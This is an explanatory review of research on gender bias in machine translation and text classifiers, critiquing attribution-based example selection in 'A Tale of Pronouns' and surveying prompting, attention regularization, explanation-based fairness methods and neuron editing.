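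*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) used a better design. For each task, setting and number of examples, it used ten fixed sets of examples, balanced the answers within each set where possible, and reported the mean and standard deviation across the ten sets. This design would also suit translation, with the non-target profession inflected the same way in every set.

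### Would other examples have worked as well?

Even a reliable advantage over random examples wouldn't show that low attribution was the cause. Attanasio and colleagues don't report the most direct check, which would be to use the sentences with the *highest* pronoun attribution as examples. If those worked equally well, the ranking wouldn't matter.

"A Tale of Pronouns" doesn't compare its examples with sentences where the model got the gender wrong. Finding those would take little extra computation, since WinoMT already gives the right gender for every sentence, whereas attribution scores took 117 of the study's 184 hours of computation. Low scores and errors may well overlap for women, if low attribution goes with masculine output. They overlap much less for men in "male" jobs. Flan-T5 gets 95% of those sentences right in Spanish, so it probably already translated a low-scoring one correctly,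 and it's unclear what the model should learn from it.

The random examples apparently came from all of WinoMT, but the low-attribution examples could come only from sentences with a score, which are those where the researchers' search had found the occupation in the translation. So the method favours occupations that the model can already translate with a standard word. Drawing the random examples from the scored sentences too would have removed this difference.

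*DETAIL* (2024) offers some evidence that attribution to single words is a poor guide to the value of whole examples. It compared ways of choosing which 10 of 20 examples to remove from a prompt. Adding up the Integrated Gradients scores of all the words in each example worked about as well as choosing at random. That approach measures how much the examples in a prompt contribute to an answer, while the 2023 method scores sentences before they enter a prompt. Even so, the result suggests that the link between word scores and an example's value needs testing.

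Finally, the paper measures translation quality only without examples, so we can't tell whether the new prompts made the translations better or worse overall. Quality is hard to measure on WinoMT because it has no reference translations. *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (2025) addressed this by hiring professional translators for 100 WinoMT sentences. Attanasio and colleagues could also have rerun their test on European Parliament proceedings with the four examples in the prompt.

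Two of the few translations printed in the paper correct the gender but contain other errors, which gives some reason for concern. With examples, Flan-T5 correctly changed "el mecánico" to "la mecánica" for a female mechanic, but it ended the sentence with "le cobrara mil dólares", where the verb should be "cobró". In another sentence, it fixed the gender of a clerk but misspelled "carpintero" (carpenter) as "carpentero", a word it had spelled correctly without examples.

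### Which translations improved

Attanasio and colleagues found 348 sentences in Flan-T5's Spanish output where the new prompt corrected the occupation. Of these, 235 were anti-stereotypical and 80 were stereotypical. (They don't explain the other 33, which may have no stereotype label.) They describe this as a higher success rate on anti-stereotypical sentences, but those sentences also had more errors to correct. Going by the accuracies without examples, Flan-T5 made about 640 errors on anti-stereotypical sentences and 230 on stereotypical ones, so the new prompt corrected them at nearly the same rate, roughly 37% and 35%.

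The prompt probably also introduced errors. A gain of 7.1 points on 3,888 sentences is a net improvement of about 276. If the count of 348 corrections is complete, about 70 sentences that had been right became wrong.

The effects varied a lot between occupations. The table shows ΔG for the Spanish occupations that improved or worsened most, on a scale where 1 equals 100 points.

| Occupation | No examples | Low-attribution examples |
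|---|---|---|
| Appraiser | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Therapist | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Sheriff | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Designer | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Editor | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Farmer | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| Veterinarian, teenager, resident, advisor (each) | 0.17 | 0.56 |

The gap for farmers and the four occupations in the last row grew by more than the gap for appraisers shrank. The gap for editors shrank by only about 0.02, yet that was among the five biggest improvements, so hardly any occupations saw their gap narrow much. The identical figures for veterinarians, teenagers, residents and advisors suggest that each comes from only a few sentences, and a few changed translations could account for them. Attanasio and colleagues say the uneven results call for more detailed checks.

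Part of the improvement may come from vocabulary. Without examples, Flan-T5 translated a female clerk as "el secretario", which has the wrong gender and is a poor choice of word. With examples, it wrote "la empleada". Attanasio and colleagues attribute this to the word "clerk" being in one of the examples. This benefit comes from seeing the word's translation, not from learning to follow the pronoun. It also shows a weakness of taking examples from the test set, where the same occupations and sentence templates recur. Random examples have the same advantage, so this affects the comparison with no examples more than the comparison between random examples and those chosen by attribution.

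Attanasio and colleagues list several limitations. They studied only two target languages, both with plenty of data, and WinoMT's templated sentences are easier to analyse than natural text. They also ran the few-shot experiments only on the largest version of each model, partly to save computation and energy. They expect the findings to hold for other sizes that translate reasonably well, but mT0's failure in German is a reason for caution, because they had judged that model good enough to translate without examples.

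### Prompting without attribution

Later work reduced bias through prompts without using attribution. In *The power of Prompts*, Sant, Escolano and colleagues (2024) tested Llama-2-7B-chat, an instruction-tuned model from Meta, on translation from English into Spanish and Catalan. Their baseline prompt already had five examples from a general translation test set, so the study tests which examples help, not just whether including examples helps.

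"A Tale of Pronouns" also tested five invented sentences in place of the general examples. They were written in the style of WinoMT, with more women and more people in jobs that contradict gender stereotypes. Spanish accuracy fell from 53.3% to 49.8%, and Catalan accuracy barely changed (46.4% to 46.6%), although ΔG in Catalan fell from 25.9 to 15.6. Examples from TED talks with more gendered language didn't raise Spanish accuracy either, even when the prompt also explained the problem of gender bias.

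Accuracy improved only when they added reasoning steps to the invented examples. Short, schematic steps joined by arrows raised it to 65.0% in Spanish and 58.8% in Catalan. In Spanish, ΔG fell from 23.7 to 9.7 and ΔS from 32.0 to 22.1. Longer, more detailed reasoning helped less, with accuracy of about 60% in Spanish. Giving this model correct translations of difficult sentences was therefore not enough, which casts some doubt on the idea behind the 2023 method. However, the models and languages differ, and Flan-T5 did improve in Spanish with examples alone.

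Sant and colleagues also found their best prompt by trial and error on WinoMT, so its score there may be inflated. But they also tested it on two other datasets, one of real-world sentences, and bias fell on both. Translation quality dropped slightly. On one Spanish test, the COMET score fell from 0.842 to 0.828.

A more direct approach is to work out the person's gender first and put it in the prompt. *Can Explicit Gender Information Improve Zero-Shot Machine Translation?* (Tran, Vu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with sentences from WinoBias. They gave a model the English sentence, asked for the person's gender and compared the probabilities it assigned to "male" and "female". Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, was right 99.34% of the time. The translation prompt then included either a tag, as in "carpenter (female)", or an instruction to use the feminine form.

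They tested five models, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, in German, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. Quality scores usually rose slightly. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the tag raised the Spanish COMET score from 85.35 to 85.79, while a deliberately wrong tag lowered it to 84.81. When Llama 3.3 judged pairs of translations, those with gender information won more often than they lost, by 18 to 40 percentage points depending on the case.

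The 99.34% suggests that a strong model has little trouble working out whom the pronoun refers to in English, at least in sentences this simple. If so, a prompt can supply the answer instead of relying on four examples to teach the model to look for it. But Tran and colleagues didn't report how often the translated occupations had the right gender, so their results don't show whether a tag would beat the 72.2% that Flan-T5 reached with four examples. The scores they did report have other weaknesses. Their version of COMET works without reference translations, like the metrics that Zaranis and colleagues found to favour masculine forms, so it may share that bias. Their judge was also the same model that had predicted the genders.

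## Can explaining a model help to make it fairer?

Attanasio and colleagues concluded that interpretability, the study of how models arrive at their outputs, is valuable "both as a diagnostic tool and a signal driving bias mitigation approaches". They also said they were the first to use interpretability scores to guide bias reduction in instruction-tuned models. That claim is narrow, since researchers, including Attanasio, had already used explanations to reduce bias in other kinds of model.

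People can use an explanation to find a bias, to choose data or examples, or to change the model. Each use needs its own evidence, because an explanation may reveal a bias without helping to remove it. "A Tale of Pronouns" used attribution to look for bias and to choose examples for the prompt, but did not change the model's weights. Its evidence for both uses is weak, given the limits of the score and Flan-T5's results in the matched comparison with random examples.

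### Making a classifier use more of the sentence

An earlier paper by Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, did change the model. It studied classifiers that detect hate speech. These often react to single words that name a group, so they may flag a harmless sentence like "As a Muslim woman, I agree". Most remedies needed a list of such words, which can leave out a relevant group.

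The 2022 method works on attention instead. BERT, the language model in the study, uses attention weights to build a new representation of each word from all the words in the sentence. If a word's attention falls almost entirely on itself, the model is learning that word with little context. The researchers measured how widely attention is spread by its entropy, where $a_{ij}$ is the weight that word $i$ gives to word $j$:

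$$H_i = -\sum_j a_{ij}\log a_{ij}$$

In a sentence of four words, equal weights of 0.25 give an entropy of 1.39, while weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.17. (The full method first averages and smooths the weights, which makes the differences smaller.) The researchers then rewarded high entropy during training:

$$L = L_C - \alpha\sum_\ell H^\ell$$

$L_C$ is the ordinary penalty for wrong classifications, $H^\ell$ is the average entropy in layer $\ell$ of the network, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the reward. Since training lowers $L$, it pushes the model to spread its attention.

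To test for bias, the researchers measured how well the classifier separated hateful from harmless sentences that mention women, on a scale where 50 is chance. In English, the method raised BERT's score from 71.0 to 80.1. A rival method with a word list reached 78.1, but only 68.6 once they took "woman" and "women" off the list. In Italian, the score rose from 47.3 to 48.6, which is still no better than chance.

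In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) later tested the method on BERT with another set of comments and got mixed results. The gap in accuracy between groups fell for gender (from 3.30 to 2.05) and religion (from 18.07 to 15.07), but rose for race (from 2.05 to 2.60). None of the remedies they compared reduced every kind of bias on every measure.

### Recognising neutrality without producing it

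Attanasio returned to translation with a newer attribution method. In *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) presented mGeNTE, a test set with 1,500 European Parliament sentences for each of four target languages (Italian, Spanish, German and Greek). Half of the English sentences show a person's gender. The rest don't, so their translations shouldn't either. For "pensioners", the Italian "i pensionati" is masculine, but "le persone pensionate" ("retired people") covers everyone.

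Five models labelled each sentence as gendered or neutral and then translated it. They usually chose the right label, but often wrote a gendered translation right after labelling a sentence neutral. To find out why, the researchers examined 4,000 outputs from the best model, Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion parameters. They used AttnLRP, which passes a score back from the output through the network and divides it among the input's tokens (words or parts of words). Then they counted how often each part of the prompt contained one of the ten highest-scoring tokens.

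The researchers left the sentence being translated out of this comparison because it always scored highest. Among the other parts of the prompt, the task definition contributed by far the most to the label. The main contributors to neutral translations were the translations in the neutral examples, the guidelines on neutral wording, and the task definition. The label "neutral" contributed about as much to gendered translations as to neutral ones, so it apparently had little effect on whether the translation that followed was neutral.

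The researchers suspect that the model uses a shortcut, labeling a sentence "gendered" if it contains a word like "he" or "her" and "neutral" otherwise. But this is also the correct rule for mGeNTE, whose neutral half contains no such words by design. Attribution can suggest which words a model used, but people still have to decide whether it should have used them.

The researchers used attribution scores to diagnose a failure but didn't test a remedy, such as using the scores to rewrite the prompt or choose better examples. A separate experiment without attribution supports part of the diagnosis. Models produced neutral translations most often when the prompt included both the guidelines and an opening instruction describing the model's role, and least often when it included neither. The researchers also describe the attribution analysis as coarse because it scores whole translations, when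 often only a few words carry gender.

### Which uses worked in hate speech detection?

Wang and colleagues ran a much broader test, with two collections of online comments, five models and 16 variants of explanation methods. They asked whether explanations could be used to detect biased predictions, choose the fairest of several models and reduce bias during training.

The researchers measured how unfair a prediction was by swapping the group mentioned in the comment. Suppose a classifier gives a comment about Muslims an 80% probability of being toxic. If the same comment gets 60% when it mentions Christians instead and 70% when it mentions Jews, the average for the other groups is 65%, and the unfairness is 15 percentage points. The researchers then checked whether unfair predictions had high attribution scores on the words that name the group.

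The best explanation methods helped identify biased predictions. In one test, the researchers ranked 4,000 predictions by a gradient-based score and flagged the top half. The average unfairness was 5.02 points in the flagged half and 0.09 in the rest. They also used GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger language model, to flag biased predictions. It flagged 399, with an average unfairness of 4.42 points, but the predictions it did not flag averaged 2.35.

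The best gradient-based methods combined the numbers for each word into a Euclidean norm, as Attanasio and colleagues had done for pronouns. The norm discards the sign, which did no harm here because a word that names a group shouldn't affect the model's decision in either direction. But a translation model needs to use "she", and the direction of that word's influence matters. Integrated Gradients, which produced the pronoun scores, also wasn't among the methods that Wang and colleagues identified as the best detectors.

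Explanations failed as a way to choose fair models. The researchers ranked candidate models by their average attribution to group words on up to 500 comments. Measuring unfairness directly on the same comments predicted the ranking on new comments more reliably, and often took less computation. They suggest that training a model to be less biased also changes its attributions, so scores from different models aren't comparable. "A Tale of Pronouns" used attribution to choose examples for a prompt, which the researchers didn't test.

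The researchers got better results by adding a penalty during training for high attribution to group words. This consistently narrowed the differences between groups in how often the models missed toxic comments, and accuracy usually fell little or not at all. Other measures of bias improved only in some settings. The researchers considered fairness as well as accuracy when setting the strength of the penalty, and they think this is why their results were better than those of an earlier study that considered only accuracy.

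Penalizing an explanation during training could also leave a model's bias in place while making it harder to detect with that explanation. After this training, attention-based scores became much worse at detecting unfair predictions, especially if the penalty had also used attention. Integrated Gradients scores also became worse at this when the penalty was gradient-based. Occlusion, which removes a word and measures how the output changes, still worked well. So it seems wise to check a model with a different method from the one used in training.

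### Objections to relying on explanations

Balkır, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Applying Explainability Methods to Improve the Fairness of NLP Models*, had already questioned the link between explanation and fairness. Most explanations cover a single prediction, so the user has to suspect a particular bias before choosing which predictions to examine. It's also hard to know how far a finding from one case applies to others. Wang and colleagues partly address the second problem by testing thousands of predictions, but they started with lists of words for race, gender and religion, and "A Tale of Pronouns" also began with a known bias.

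Balkır and colleagues add that some unwanted associations reflect real patterns, such as the uneven distribution of women and men across occupations. An explanation can't be used to decide whether a model should rely on such an association. They also warn of "fairwashing", in which someone manipulates a model so that explanations hide its use of gender or race.

Improving explanations may not improve fairness either. In *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023) trained text classifiers with methods meant to reduce bias and methods meant to produce explanations that people find plausible. They found that fairness and explainability were "orthogonal", or unrelated, and that the methods meant to reduce bias didn't always make the models fairer.

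The most important objection for translation is about what "fair" means. According to Balkır and colleagues, fairness metrics nearly always measure outcomes, while explanations concern the process behind them. Because researchers lack a better definition of a fair process, they usually check whether a model uses words tied to a protected trait, such as gendered pronouns. This check makes sense for a program that sorts job applications, but a translation model that passed it would ignore "she" and misgender women. Attanasio and colleagues instead treated too little use of the pronoun as the fault, although nobody knows what attribution score would count as enough.

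### Removing the stereotype but keeping "she"

Researchers can also use explanations to find the parts of a network that produce a bias, and then edit them. In *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing*, Yu and Ananiadou (2025) looked for neurons (the small units that make up each layer) that influence how a model completes sentences like "The nurse is a". Depending on the occupation, some neurons raised the probability of words like "herself" and "woman" and lowered that of "himself" and "male", or did the reverse.

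Other neurons affected gender but also supported the model's general abilities. Switching off two of these in Llama-7B cut its accuracy in reading comprehension from 63.5% to 31.5% and in arithmetic from 51.9% to 7.5%. The researchers therefore excluded neurons that act mainly at the start of the text, as these do, and shortlisted 150 others. They switched off each one in turn, measured the effect on bias and arithmetic, and selected 50 to edit.

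| Llama-7B | StereoSet (100 is ideal) | WinoGender gap (0 is ideal) | Science questions (%) | Arithmetic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.5 | 0.95 | 70.7 | 51.9 |
| Selected neurons edited | 61.6 | 0.81 | 70.5 | 52.0 |
| Fine-tuned against stereotypes | 65.3 | 0.63 | 62.6 | 54.2 |
| Neurons chosen by an earlier method | 70.4 | 0.73 | 25.4 | 2.0 |

Editing the selected neurons preserved the model's abilities but made it only slightly fairer. In Vicuna-7B, a related model, the score on StereoSet, a test of bias, rose only from 60.1 to 61.0. With the methods that reduced bias more, Llama-7B did worse on science questions, and the earlier way of choosing neurons left the model almost unable to do arithmetic.

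None of these tests checks whether the model still treats "sister" as female. To measure this, Veloso and Schütze (2026) built *GKnow*, a benchmark that separates factual gender, as in "The sister is nice, isn't she", from stereotypes, as in "The nurse is nice, isn't she". They used Integrated Gradients to find the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that contributed most to stereotyped answers, and switched off the top 50. The average probability of the stereotyped answer fell from 67.7% to 47.0%, but the probability of the correct answer to factual prompts also fell, from 91.5% to 79.9%. Before the change, the correct gender was the more probable answer in every factual prompt. Afterwards, it was more probable in about 90% of them.

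Switching off only ten neurons had milder effects, with a drop of 4.1 points for stereotypes and 1.4 for facts. In both cases the stereotypes weakened more than the factual knowledge, so the two are not identical. But a benchmark that tests only stereotypes would miss the loss of knowledge. Veloso and Schütze chose neurons without the safeguards that Yu and Ananiadou used, so their results don't show that every edit of this kind would do the same harm.

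GKnow also looked for circuits, small sets of connections that can reproduce most of a model's behaviour on a task. The circuit for inferring gender from a stereotyped noun ("The nurse identifies as") fully reproduced Llama's performance at inferring it from a pronoun ("She identifies as"). A translation model has to stop relying on stereotypes while still using pronouns. If the same connections support both, weakening them could make the model worse at using "she" and push it back towards the masculine. This could happen even if the stereotype gap (ΔS) shrank. However, GKnow covers only English, and its findings may not carry over to languages with grammatical gender.

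Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025), in *Dual Debiasing*, tried to separate the two signals. Their method, 2DAMA, edits a model's weights to remove patterns linked to stereotyped occupations, but spares patterns strongly linked to factual gender in words like "king" and "queen". In Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, it cut the influence of stereotypes on the choice between "he" and "she" by 47%, and the influence of factual gender by 37%. An earlier version without this protection cut both by more than 70%. On WinoBias, which tests whether a model links English pronouns to the right occupation, 2DAMA roughly halved the model's stereotype gap, from 36.8 to 18.7. The researchers report that the method also reduces bias in translation from English into three languages.
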